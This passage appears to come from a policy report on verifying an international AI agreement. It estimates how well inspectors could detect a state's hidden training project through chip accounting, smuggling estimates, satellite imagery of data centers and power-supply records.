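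In a simplified example, a violator gains almost nothing by using fewer chips for longer. Suppose that inspectors check ten randomly chosen chips a month, and that checking any chip used in the run would reveal it. If the violator uses a tenth of the stock for three months, the chance that all thirty checks miss is 0.9³⁰, so the inspectors succeed 96 percent of the time. If it uses a hundredth of the stock for thirty months, they still succeed 95 percent of the time, because each check is a tenth as likely to find a chip used in the run but there are 300 checks.

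Inspectors draw their samples only from declared chips, so this result doesn't apply to a hidden site. There, the total risk stays the same only if the hazard rate falls in proportion to the number of chips. The risk from satellites may fall much faster. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a site with a tenth as many chips can lack the distinctive cooling equipment altogether, and ten times as many satellite passes add little if the building looks like a supermarket in the images. Other risks may hardly fall at all. One unhappy engineer can expose a small site as easily as a large one, and has ten times as long to do it. Whether a small, slow project is safer for the state than a big, fast one depends on which of these risks is larger.

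Hazard rates also show whether a long search will eventually succeed. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) considers a weakness in an AI system that several kinds of testing might reveal. It proves that testers will eventually find the weakness even if the chance of discovery falls each round, as long as the chances add up to infinity. If the yearly chances of finding a hidden project were 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, only one project in eleven would stay hidden for ten years, and all would eventually be found. If the chances were 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, 55 percent would stay hidden for ten years and half would never be found.

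The sum can converge if the verifier gradually loses interest, or if the project leaves most of its evidence in the first few years and very little afterwards. Eventual detection is also a weak guarantee for a verifier that has to stop a training run before it finishes.

Published arms-control work offers at least one model with rates over time. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) calculates the risk from secret nuclear programs over a planning period of *T* years as

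*R*(*T*) = ∫λ(*t*)[1 − Pr(*Dₜ*)] d*t*.

Here λ is the rate at which states attempt secret programs, not the rate at which a verifier finds them, and Pr(*Dₜ*) is the probability of detection. That probability depends on the balance between technologies that help states build weapons and those that help others detect the programs. The Belfer Center's summary of *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* reports that simulations compared smooth, AI-driven growth in weapons-building technologies with stepwise improvements in detection technologies. The mismatch between them made detection more uncertain, and the article concludes that detection may no longer be enough unless governments also control the technologies that help proliferators.

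*R*(*T*), which the article calls a probability, is the expected number of undetected attempts and can exceed one. With one attempt every five years and a 50 percent chance of detecting each, the expected number of undetected attempts over twenty years is two. If attempts occur independently, the probability of at least one undetected program is 1 − *e*⁻², or 86 percent.

The detection figure also needs caution. The article sets its model to match the International Atomic Energy Agency's target of about a 90 percent chance of detecting a significant diversion of nuclear material, and infers that inspectors would miss about 10 percent of undeclared enrichment. But a target isn't a measured success rate, and inspectors who can detect material missing from a declared stock may have much more trouble finding an undeclared plant. Similarly, in AI verification, finding unknown buildings may be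 much harder than counting known chips.

### Adding up weak evidence

A verifier is likely to collect several inconclusive signs of a hidden project rather than detect it in a single event. The standard way to combine these signs is with likelihood ratios. A sign's likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing it if there is a hidden project, divided by the probability of seeing it if there isn't. For example, if a steady electrical load is five times as common at hidden AI sites as at otherwise similar buildings, its ratio is five. The verifier starts with the odds that a given building is a hidden site and multiplies them by the ratio for each sign.

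The starting odds that a particular building is a hidden AI site are usually low. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 MW, and cryptocurrency mines and factories also have large, constant loads. Suppose one of 1,000 candidate buildings is a hidden AI site, so the odds for each building are 1 to 999. Analysts then find four signs at one of the buildings.

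- The cooling equipment is too large for the building (ratio 10).
- The electrical load barely changes between day and night (ratio 5).
- A missing consignment of AI chips was last recorded nearby (ratio 20).
- An informant reports that the owner is hiring people who have trained large models (ratio 20).

The first three signs have a combined ratio of 1,000, which brings the odds that the building is the hidden site to about even. The informant's report then raises the probability to 95 percent. None of the four signs alone would have brought it close to that level, since even a ratio of 20 gives only a 2 percent chance.

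Much like the stage formula, this multiplication depends on independence. Each ratio has to measure what a sign adds to the signs before it. Large cooling equipment and a constant load both show that the building contains a lot of machinery that runs constantly, and a cryptocurrency mine would produce both. Once analysts have seen the cooling equipment, the load might be worth a ratio of 1.5 instead of 5, which lowers the final probability from 95 to 86 percent. Suppose they then learn that the location of the missing chips came from the same informant as the report about hiring. If the two reports are either both true or both false, the second adds no evidence, and the probability falls further, to 23 percent.

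Intelligence services call the second problem circular reporting, and secrecy makes it worse. If two governments each tell the verifier that they have a source inside the project but won't say who it is, the verifier can't tell whether they are relying on the same person.

False alarms also accumulate. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* applies the product formula to harmless requests that filters block by mistake, and the same arithmetic applies to innocent buildings. If each of four methods wrongly flags 2 percent of 1,000 innocent sites, and the errors are independent, the verifier will wrongly suspect about 78 sites. If it investigates only sites that at least two methods flag, it will investigate about two of the innocent ones.

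The stricter rule also misses more real projects. If the four stage chances in the original example are chances of obtaining a sign, the verifier gets at least one sign from 66 percent of projects by the end of the run, but two or more from only 24 percent. With the mixture of careless and well-hidden projects, it gets two or more from 29 percent. A common cause therefore reduces the number of projects the verifier notices but increases the number it can corroborate. The additional corroborated projects are almost all careless ones.

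A high probability may not be enough to establish a violation. In the early 1960s, seismologists could not always tell an underground nuclear test from an earthquake, and negotiators had to decide how many inspections would be enough to settle doubtful cases. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* (2026) recounts that in 1963 Khrushchev offered three a year and Washington wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty to tolerate, not the results of technical calculations. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests.

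An estimate of the chance of detection can depend heavily on the standard of proof. A passage from the AI Futures Project's analysis, quoted by one of its readers, estimates how many chips China could divert before a deal without the United States getting "unambiguous evidence of violation". By that standard, a diversion that American intelligence considered 90 percent likely might still count as successful. But it would hardly be secret, and a suspicion that strong would be more than enough reason to request an inspection. An inspector's count of the chips would be evidence with an enormous likelihood ratio, and it would not depend on the informant. The time it takes to get from suspicion to a count is a separate problem.

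### Measuring the dependence

The most direct test of whether detection methods are independent would use sites whose locations the organizers already know. Separate teams would search for the same sites with different methods, without sharing results, and the organizers would compare what each team missed. Suppose there are 100 sites, satellite analysts find 40, and analysts with power data find 30. If the methods are independent, about 12 sites should be found by both teams and about 42 by neither. If 25 are found by both and 55 by neither, the methods tend to miss the same sites. Repeating the comparison among sites of similar size would show how much of the overlap is due to size.

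Tests on declared data centers would be convenient but would not show how good secrecy affects detection, because nobody tried to hide those sites. Measuring that effect would require exercises in which one team tries to conceal a project and others look for it. Baker and colleagues already recommend pilot programs and adversarial testing for the technologies they describe. With little extra work, those exercises could also measure how much the methods' failures depend on one another, if the organizers recorded which methods failed on the same occasions as well as how often each one failed. It would still be hard to imitate a state that can threaten its employees' families, or a project that lasts for years.

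Records of past secret weapons programs are more realistic but have a serious bias, because historians can only study programs that somebody eventually discovered or admitted to. The usual way to estimate how many cases two searches both missed is to use the overlap between their findings, which assumes that the searches are independent. In the example above, an investigator who saw only the results would multiply 40 by 30, divide by 25, and conclude that there were 48 sites in total. Since the two teams found 45 between them, only three would seem to be missing, but there are actually 55 sites, so the teams missed ten.

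Programs that governments later confessed to, or that were revealed when archives opened, are especially informative because some of them escaped every detection method at the time. There are few such programs, and they involved other technologies. For hidden AI projects, how much the chances of detection depend on one another remains mostly a matter of judgment, even among people who have studied the problem closely. The AI Futures Project reports that many of its team members had different intuitions about covert projects while writing Plan A, and that they are still substantially uncertain. They think further work could improve the analysis considerably.

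## Whether enough chips can be obtained unnoticed

Chip acquisition has the most real-world evidence of any stage, because smugglers have been getting AI chips past US export controls for several years and outsiders have tried to count them. The number of chips a hidden project needs depends on which compute limit it would exceed. At 40 percent of peak speed, a one-year run needs about 80 H100s to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, 800 to reach 10²⁵ and 80,000 to reach 10²⁷. Even 80,000 is only 0.4 percent of the roughly 20.2 million H100-equivalents in the world at the end of 2025. A verifier could therefore account for 99 percent of all AI chips and still miss enough for a run that breaks any of the proposed bans.

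### How records could account for each chip

Nvidia designs its chips and pays TSMC to make them. TSMC fabricates the processor, then joins it to stacks of high-bandwidth memory in a step called advanced packaging. Packaging is also a chokepoint because, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, no alternative to TSMC's process exists at a comparable scale or yield. Companies such as Dell and Super Micro build the finished chips into servers, which reach their final owners directly or through distributors.

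Inspectors could check each step of production against the one before. An H100 contains five working stacks of memory, so a packaging line that received five million stacks should turn out a million chips. If the plant reported only 950,000 and couldn't show the other 250,000 stacks, as spares or scrap, up to 50,000 chips might have left unrecorded. A registry could then track each chip by serial number, and inspectors could compare the registry with the chips they found in the servers.

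Today's records get worse as chips move away from the factory. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a Center for a New American Security (CNAS) paper, explains that American exporters face criminal penalties only for willful violations. This gives them little legal reason to investigate their customers' customers, and chip companies often don't know where their products end up. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) notes that US rules require exporters to trace end users, but finds gaps in enforcement and calls for stronger checks on intermediaries. The chokepoints are therefore much better for learning how many chips exist than who has them.

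### Why a chip with no known owner may not be hidden

Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them, though both figures are in H100-equivalents rather than physical chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* converts each type of chip according to how many 8-bit operations it can perform per second, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million H100s. The data run to the end of 2025, and the world's stock of chips has grown since.

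Epoch AI divided up total sales among chip owners, so "traced" also overstates what it did. Epoch AI's *Methodology* starts from evidence that five big American companies accounted for about half of Nvidia's revenue from its flagship AI chips in 2023–2025, then uses analysts' estimates and the companies' capital spending to work out each one's share. With their other chips included, the five owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Google alone has about 5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly a quarter of the total. These estimates are good for identifying the largest owners, but they wouldn't show it if one of the five had 50,000 fewer chips than analysts believe.

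The remaining 4.5 million H100-equivalents consist of 1.12 million that Epoch AI attributes to Chinese customers as a group and 3.36 million that belong to "other" owners, meaning customers outside the largest cloud companies, the leading AI developers and China. This category would include a university with a well-publicized supercomputer, for example. Most of the chips in it probably have owners who would declare them if an agreement required it.

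Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to trace much of the 4.5 million chips, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat that as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. The largest cluster is almost certainly smaller, because a million untraced chips would have many different owners. But it could also be larger, since known owners can hide chips too. Epoch AI records who owns computing power, but not where it is or who uses it, and excludes smuggled chips from its Chinese total. A chip that went to China through a cloud company in Malaysia may still be listed under the company that first bought it.

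### How many chips smugglers have moved

Epoch AI estimated chip smuggling into China through 2025 in two ways, from evidence about chips leaving legal supply chains and from evidence about their sale in China. The two estimates should roughly agree, because every smuggled chip has to go through both steps.

The first estimate starts from public allegations of smuggling, which add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up almost nine-tenths of that total. In one, US prosecutors accuse Supermicro employees of sending $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that passed them on to China. In the other, a Singaporean cloud company called Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Most of the allegations remain unproven in court, and Epoch AI allows for the possibility that none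 of Megaspeed's missing processors went to China. Epoch AI then adds an allowance for unreported smuggling and reaches a median estimate of about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

The second estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one handles. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes there were between 38 and 150 sellers, most handling between 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It then scales up the result to account for buyers who arrange their own imports, which gives a median of about 700,000 chips.

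The combined median is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3 percent of the world's stock at the time and a third of China's.

The CNAS estimate covers only 2024. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, extended it to 2025. The table gives medians and 90 percent ranges from Epoch AI's comparison of the estimates.

| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents |
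|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–2025 | 378,000 (191,000–1,012,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 2024–2025 | 466,000 (211,000–1,086,000) | 663,000 (294,000–1,593,000) |

The three chip counts are fairly close. Epoch AI's totals are higher in H100-equivalents mainly because it thinks smugglers moved more of the newest models. However, the estimates are not fully independent, since ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figures and Epoch AI took much of its model of Chinese sellers from the same CNAS paper. If CNAS misjudged the number of sellers, all three estimates could be wrong in the same direction.

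Experts have underestimated chip smuggling before. In October 2023, Grunewald and Fist thought there was an even chance that a concerted effort would smuggle more than 12,500 chips in 2024. Their later median estimate for that year was about 140,000, eleven times as many.

### How much of the smuggling anyone noticed

Epoch AI assumes that the public allegations cover about a quarter of the computing power that smugglers diverted. It gives a 90 percent range of 10 to 80 percent in the main text and 10 to 60 percent in a note. The assumption draws on detection rates for tax evasion (25 percent) and corporate fraud (33 percent), and nobody has measured the rate for chips. The evidence from Chinese sellers provides a partial check. If smugglers moved 660,000 H100-equivalents, the allegations cover about 45 percent of the total, or somewhat less after removing false ones. That share would be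 19 percent at the high end of Epoch AI's range for the total and nearly 100 percent at the low end.

Two very large cases account for most of the chips in the allegations, so investigators could have noticed a large share of the chips while missing nearly every small operation. If they did, that share would overstate a verifier's chance of finding a project with only a few thousand chips.

Journalists did much of the work of detecting chip smuggling into China. Grunewald and Fist count six news outlets that independently reported large-scale smuggling in 2024. They also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though they call these data patchy and probably unreliable. The trade was this visible because selling the chips is legal inside China and sellers advertise to find customers, which a government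 buying for itself wouldn't have to do.

The official effort was small. Grunewald and Fist report that the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that enforces export controls, had six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia, and reportedly only two in-house Mandarin speakers. Chinese law and an agreement with Beijing also limited its investigations in China. A well-funded verifier with a right to inspect should do much better. But the smugglers were mostly businesses working for profit, and a state's own intelligence service might be harder to catch.

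Much of the detection came after delivery. Epoch AI points out that catching a repeat offender exposes earlier shipments, which makes smuggling easier to detect than to intercept. The Supermicro indictment describes $510 million worth of servers that reached China in April and May 2025, and it became public within about a year of those shipments. The authorities were suspicious long before the indictment revealed the allegations, and the Bureau had already put a hold on Supermicro's shipments to the front company. The date of the hold would matter to a verifier, which could start looking for the servers then.

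An inspection does little to expose smuggling if the inspectors are checking something else. One broker's order for 2,400 H100s was so large that Nvidia sent staff to check that the customer had installed the equipment properly, but Epoch AI still counts those chips as smuggled.

US authorities have also tried to track chips physically. Nusca (2025), in *U.S. secretly tracked AI shipments to see if they ended up*, relays a Reuters report that they hid location trackers in selected shipments of Dell and Super Micro servers, typically in the packaging, to build cases against smugglers. A tracker could lead investigators to a warehouse far sooner than an audit of invoices would, but it only helps with shipments they already suspect, and one in the packaging stops being useful when somebody throws the box away.

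### Chips set aside before an agreement

A state that plans ahead may not need smugglers, because it can buy chips openly until the rules change. Gregory Allen testified to the US House science committee that Nvidia's disclosed sales to China exceeded $9 billion in the year to October 2023, when it could still legally export the A800 and H800 there. According to Epoch AI, Chinese customers later bought almost $18 billion of another export model, the H20, equivalent to about 220,000 H100s. Sellers have records of these purchases, and the state would start cheating when it declared fewer chips than it had bought.

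The AI Futures Project estimates that China could divert 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power (an 80 percent interval) without leaving "unambiguous evidence of violation." A reader who quoted the estimate put the median at 1.5 million H100-equivalents. The estimate assumes that China makes a competent effort starting one year before a deal and that the US government carries out its side of Plan A competently.

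Other figures for the same danger look inconsistent with this one until they are converted to the same scale. The table converts them using the scenario's world stock of 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029.

| Figure | Share of world stock | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Low end of the interval | 0.1% | 200,000 |
| Hidden project in the scenario's branch | 0.25% | 500,000 |
| Median diversion | 0.75% | 1.5 million |
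| High end of the interval | 1.4% | 2.8 million |
| Chips left over if inspectors trace 98.5% | 1.5% | 3 million |

The median of 1.5 million chips is what China might acquire, before allowing for the chance that someone detects the project later. The 500,000 is an assumption for one branch of the story, well inside the interval but only a third of the median. The 98.5 percent comes from Astral Codex Ten. If it applies to the whole stock, the chips left over slightly exceed the high end of the interval, which would make it a pessimistic case. If it applies only to the half of the stock used for AI research, the remainder equals the median of 1.5 million, though that may be a coincidence. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, which summarizes an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, puts about 99 percent of the relevant computing power in large data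 centers that governments could declare.

Whether a hidden project has 500,000 or 1.5 million chips affects the argument that it would be too slow to be dangerous. The AI Futures Project's best guess is that cutting research computing power tenfold makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, six times slower. If the same relationship holds for much smaller projects, one with the median of 1.5 million chips would advance about 2.4 times as fast as the scenario's project, which has 500,000.

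Smuggling gives some reason to think the interval is too low. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips was about 3 percent of the world's stock, twice the interval's upper end, and private businesses moved most of them in two years. But enforcement was weak, and the trade was hardly secret. Plan A also projects a far larger stock. If it grows at a constant rate from 20.2 million to 200 million H100-equivalents in three years, the world adds about 107 million in the last year before the deal. A state would then have to divert 1.4 percent of that year's additions to obtain 1.5 million, about three times what smugglers moved in all of 2025.

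The chance of detection depends heavily on how well inspectors could trace chips that had already been sold. Astral Codex Ten expects the largest data centers to be obvious and customer records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC to lead to most of the other chips. In the Supermicro case, those records would have led to a front company. But prosecutors say the company had nowhere to store or use so many servers, so an auditor who compared its purchases with its floor space and electricity supply would have seen that something was wrong.

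Friedman is more skeptical in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. He argues that both sides would have to trust each other's initial declarations, which cover about 99 percent of the world's AI computing power in Plan A. He also points out that, by Plan A's own assessment, core work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring has not started or is not on track. If inspectors had to begin with today's tools, the 0.1 percent end of the interval would seem optimistic.

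### Smuggling from tracked production

Smuggling would be easier to detect under an agreement if the verifier tracked every new chip, because a chip would be reported missing as soon as it failed to arrive at a monitored data center. In the Supermicro case, the manufacturer had a recorded buyer, and the servers disappeared afterwards. Stealing chips in transit is easier for a project that needs fewer of them, but Koopmanschap and Barten find no particular size at which tracking stops working.

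Grunewald and Fist recommend that chip designers also add software that lets an owner prove a chip is not in China. A chip that stopped responding would attract attention even if its paperwork was in order. The proof usually depends on a secret key stored in the chip, and anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location. The software would not help detect smuggling of chips sold without it.

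### Secret manufacture

Koopmanschap and Barten expect covert factories for frontier AI chips to remain infeasible in the coming years. If an agreement eventually covered chips simple enough for a small factory to make, that factory would still be larger and easier to find than the data center it supplied.

A known factory that makes more chips than it reports is a more realistic danger. China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, makes Huawei's Ascend AI chips, and outsiders can only estimate how many of them work. In *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024) reported that Chinese companies were evading US sanctions and described a network of chip factories connected with Huawei. Outside analysts could evidently identify the factories, but without inspectors inside, they couldn't count the chips the factories made.

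The companies at the chokepoints can also supply the wrong customer. Grunewald and Fist count Ascend chips that TSMC made among China's sources of computing power, and mention an investigation into TSMC's role. An agreement would therefore need inspectors to check where TSMC's chips go as well as how many it makes, and to have the same access to SMIC. Plan A provides for auditors in the factories of both countries.

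### How long acquisition takes and how likely detection is

A small purchase can be completed quickly. Grunewald and Fist report that smuggled chips took weeks rather than months to arrive in 2024. The broker's 2,400 H100s could have reached 10²⁴ FLOP in 12 days or 10²⁵ in four months. The Supermicro indictment gives a rough pace for larger purchases. The $510 million worth of servers would be roughly 29,000 H100-equivalents if they had the same mix of chips as the whole $2.5 billion worth. At that rate, a buyer would need almost six months to obtain 80,000. The AI Futures Project allows a year for diverting about 1.5 million.

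If a project bought tens of thousands of chips the way smugglers do now, a reasonable guess is that there is a 25 percent chance someone would eventually discover the purchase, though the evidence is consistent with anything from 10 to 60 percent. The chance of detecting the project itself at this stage is lower, because discovery often comes after delivery, and an investigator who exposes a front company may still not know where the chips went or what they are for. The 20 percent used for chip acquisition in the earlier worked example is therefore plausible for a large project, but probably too high for one that needs only a few thousand chips.

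Smuggling cases are weaker evidence about the other routes. Auditors' chance of detecting chips that a state bought legally but never declared depends on how well they can check its declaration against sellers' records. If every new chip is tracked and inspectors have access to every factory, the chance of noticing a large theft should be much higher than one in four, but nobody has tried such monitoring with AI chips.

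A random sample would provide better evidence than more allegations, because it would include chips that nobody suspects. Suppose inspectors picked 1,000 serial numbers at random from a year's sales records and tried to find the chips. If 30 were missing, the missing share of that year's sales would be about 3 percent, and very likely between 2 and 4 percent. Some would be missing for innocent reasons, such as the owner having scrapped them, but the result would still show whether Epoch AI's estimate was roughly right.

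Inspectors would need a much larger sample to rule out a small project. If all chips were equally powerful and inspectors found every chip in a sample of about 760, they could conclude with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 80,000 out of 20.2 million were missing. To conclude with the same confidence that fewer than 800 were missing, they would have to find every chip in a sample of about 76,000. Either test requires a reliable list of serial numbers and access to the buildings where the chips are supposed to be. Grunewald and Fist think the US government could start the list under existing law by requiring companies to report exports, re-exports and changes of ownership. A list started now would cover many of the chips a state might later try to hide.

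## Whether the site and its power supply can be hidden

A state that has kept 80,000 chips secret still needs a building to run them in. The building is hard to make inconspicuous because its cooling equipment usually stands outdoors. Whether anyone would recognize it from above depends mainly on the site's size and how hard the builders try to disguise it. Almost all the published evidence concerns sites that nobody tried to disguise.

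### What satellite images show

A large data center is built in much the same order as any large building. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* lists the visible steps, from clearing the land, through the foundations, steel frame and roof, to the cooling equipment and substations. It follows a 100 MW data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, through these steps. In May 2024, before any public announcement, the site had only storage units and two fenced yards. On October 14, the day before the developer Khazna announced breaking ground, a free image with pixels ten meters across showed the outline of the facility. In April 2025, Khazna announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations.

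An analyst who knows where to look can therefore check a builder's claims quite closely. The analyst would have learned very little from the first image, since almost any construction project could begin with a fenced yard.

A finished site is easier to recognize. Epoch AI looks for cooling units with fans on top, a row of backup generators, and a substation, which together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory. These signs vary by country. In China, for example, substations are often inside a plain rectangular building, with only the cables showing. Recognizing the equipment requires satellite images with pixels of about 50 centimeters or less, and counting the fans on each cooling unit requires pixels of about 30 centimeters.

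Epoch AI gets low-resolution satellite images roughly every three days, weather permitting, but high-resolution ones only sporadically. A verifier would probably use the low-resolution images to find new construction, then buy high-resolution ones of anything suspicious. The Federation of American Scientists puts commercial prices at about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer. At the lowest price, one set of images covering all of China would cost about $144 million. A government could afford that but a research group could not, and the larger governments have their own satellites. Choosing which of millions of buildings to examine more closely is a harder problem than paying for the images.

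Thermal images can show that a data center is running, but they may not show whether it is used for AI. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a working data center may stand out because its temperature hardly changes over the day. SatVu (2025), a company that sells thermal images from space, published one with 3.5-meter resolution that showed activity in the cooling systems and substations of a large data center in Rockdale, Texas. That site belongs to a bitcoin-mining company, and an AI site could look much the same.

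### Estimating the size of a site

Analysts can do more than recognize cooling equipment. Epoch AI collected specifications for hundreds of cooling products and worked out how much heat a unit can remove, given its type, its floor area, and the number and diameter of its fans. It then calculates

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead,

total facility power = IT power × peak PUE.

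IT power is what the computers and their network use. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the whole site's power capacity divided by that of its computing equipment. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts it at around 1.3 for a typical site.

At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each. Its model estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly what the water flow in a permit document implies. If the building's total power use is 1.1 times that of its computing equipment, this is enough cooling for about 190 MW of computing equipment.

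The model isn't always so accurate. A unit's real capacity can be twice or half the estimate, depending on how the operator runs it. Where Epoch AI could compare the model's results with other evidence, they were between 77 and 118 percent of the reference value, but this wasn't an independent test because Epoch AI had tuned the model on the same cases. Epoch AI expects four in five estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4. For Colossus, which Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis, the estimates ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, while the published capacity was 300 MW.

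The number of chips a given amount of power can run is also uncertain. About 190 MW would run 130,000 to 150,000 H100s, or about 225,000 H100-equivalents of newer hardware as efficient as that of Colossus 2. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 runs 1.1 million H100-equivalents on 946 MW. The difference hardly matters to a verifier, because either number is above every cluster limit in the proposed agreements.

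Misidentifying the type of equipment is a more serious mistake. Epoch AI initially mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, and estimated that one building used 1.5 gigawatts (GW), far more than a building of its size could use. It also can't apply its model to Amazon's standard data centers, which have no obvious fans outside but can house tens of thousands of Trainium chips, Amazon's own AI processors. These buildings are the best reason to doubt that a large site can always be recognized from outside, because Amazon wasn't trying to hide anything.

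Epoch AI expects that design to become less practical. According to its *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a rack of 72 recent Nvidia chips uses over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a typical rack in a non-AI data center. Fans and ordinary air conditioning can't remove that much heat from so small a space, so operators use liquid cooling connected to large equipment outside. A violator with older chips, or one willing to spread its racks out, would have less need for liquid cooling.

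### Finding a site that nobody has announced

Epoch AI usually starts its search for a data center with a tip. For instance, *The New York Times* mentioned Amazon data centers in Madison County, Mississippi. Analysts found a large area of cleared land there and recognized the buildings because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana.

The Federation of American Scientists concludes that ordinary satellite images are poorly suited to finding even very large data centers from scratch, because the buildings may look too generic. Epoch AI seems more confident, arguing that companies can't easily hide a gigawatt site because its cooling systems are so hard to miss. But Epoch AI's example, OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has about a million H100-equivalents, more than twelve times the 80,000 that would reach 10²⁷ FLOP in a year. The argument is good for sites like Abilene but gives little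 reason to think a site a tenth of the size would be hard to hide.

Epoch AI's catalog has grown quickly. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quoted Epoch AI's estimate that, as of November 2025, the catalog covered 15 percent of the AI computing power delivered worldwide. Koopmanschap and Barten use the same figure. By November 6, 2026, Epoch AI put its coverage at 45 percent, with a 90 percent range from 30 to 78. Much of what was missing a year earlier was evidently missing because nobody had yet done the work of adding it. The remaining gap is also weak evidence of concealment, since Epoch AI gives priority to the largest sites and warns that many data centers under 100 MW could add up to a lot of computing power.

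Outsiders have also identified projects that developers kept secret for business reasons. Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers*, a data vendor's account of its own search, notes that there is no public queue of American data center projects to download, and that developers hide behind holding companies for as long as they can. Meta, for example, used the name Wildcat LLC. Analysts have studied sites outside the United States too. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* summarizes a study of Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, that estimates the site's computing capacity at 7 percent of Colossus 2's, or about 78,000 H100-equivalents. But no government was working to keep analysts away from any of these projects.

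Joshua Clymer's *Data Center Classifier* (2025) provides the most direct evidence on recognizing data centers from images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it identified every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. One of the smallest was a university cluster.

Koopmanschap and Barten's cutoff of 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on this analysis, which leaves much uncertain. The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the classifier might start to fail anywhere in that range. It missed all four small sites, but at the usual 95 percent confidence level, that result is compatible with a true detection chance of up to about 50 percent for such sites. Koopmanschap and Barten don't say how many sites were above 10 MW. If there were 20, finding them all would show only that the true detection rate is probably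 above 86 percent.

They don't give a false-alarm rate either, and a national search would need a low one. If a classifier checked a million large buildings and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, it would produce a thousand false alarms alongside a handful of real sites. This may be why the Federation of American Scientists still describes automated detection as mostly conceptual. Nobody had disguised the sites in the sample, so the perfect score above 10 MW is closer to an upper limit on how well this method would work against a state that was hiding a site.

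### How the signs fade as a site shrinks

The cutoff is near 10 MW because, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, large cooling towers are economical only above 5 to 10 MW. Smaller data centers use the same cooling equipment as neighboring buildings. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones, so towers beside a small building stand out.

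The table sets out Koopmanschap and Barten's judgments by size. The loads allow for networking and other overhead.

| H100-equivalents | Steady load | Cooling equipment | If nobody disguises the site | If somebody does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100–150 MW | Many cooling towers or large chillers | Detectable | Difficult to conceal, but nobody can rule it out |
| 10,000 | 10–15 MW | Tall ground-mounted towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly detectable | Nobody can rule it out |
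| 1,000 | 1–1.5 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those of a hospital or supermarket | Much harder to detect | Harder still |
| 100 | 100–150 kW | A few ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-meter container | No distinctive outward sign | There is little left to disguise |

Aircraft and drones can photograph a site from the side and in much finer detail than satellites can, which might settle a doubtful case at 1,000 H100-equivalents. The photographs still show only the outside of the building.

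The sizes in the first column will grow as chips become more efficient. Epoch AI's *Fluidstack Lake Mariner* lists a site with 16 MW of IT power and about 20,000 H100-equivalents. At that ratio, a site just below 10 MW could hold 12,000 H100-equivalents, so a verifier with the same satellites would miss larger projects than before.

### What the power supply adds

A site of 100,000 H100s needs its own substation or power plant, and either may be visible. The local utility at Colossus published a satellite image marking two substations, one with a planned capacity of 150 MW. The Federation of American Scientists noticed a third substation of about the same size and inferred that it could also supply around 150 MW. The utility itself announced that the site would receive another 150 MW that autumn.

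Utility records would show the load but not its purpose, and many factories and large hospitals also use a steady 10 MW. A load of 150 MW is rarer but still not conclusive. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 American cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each. The largest use up to 500 MW. A verifier might have to visit a few dozen sites to check every unexplained 150 MW load in a large country, but hundreds or thousands to check every unexplained 10 MW load.

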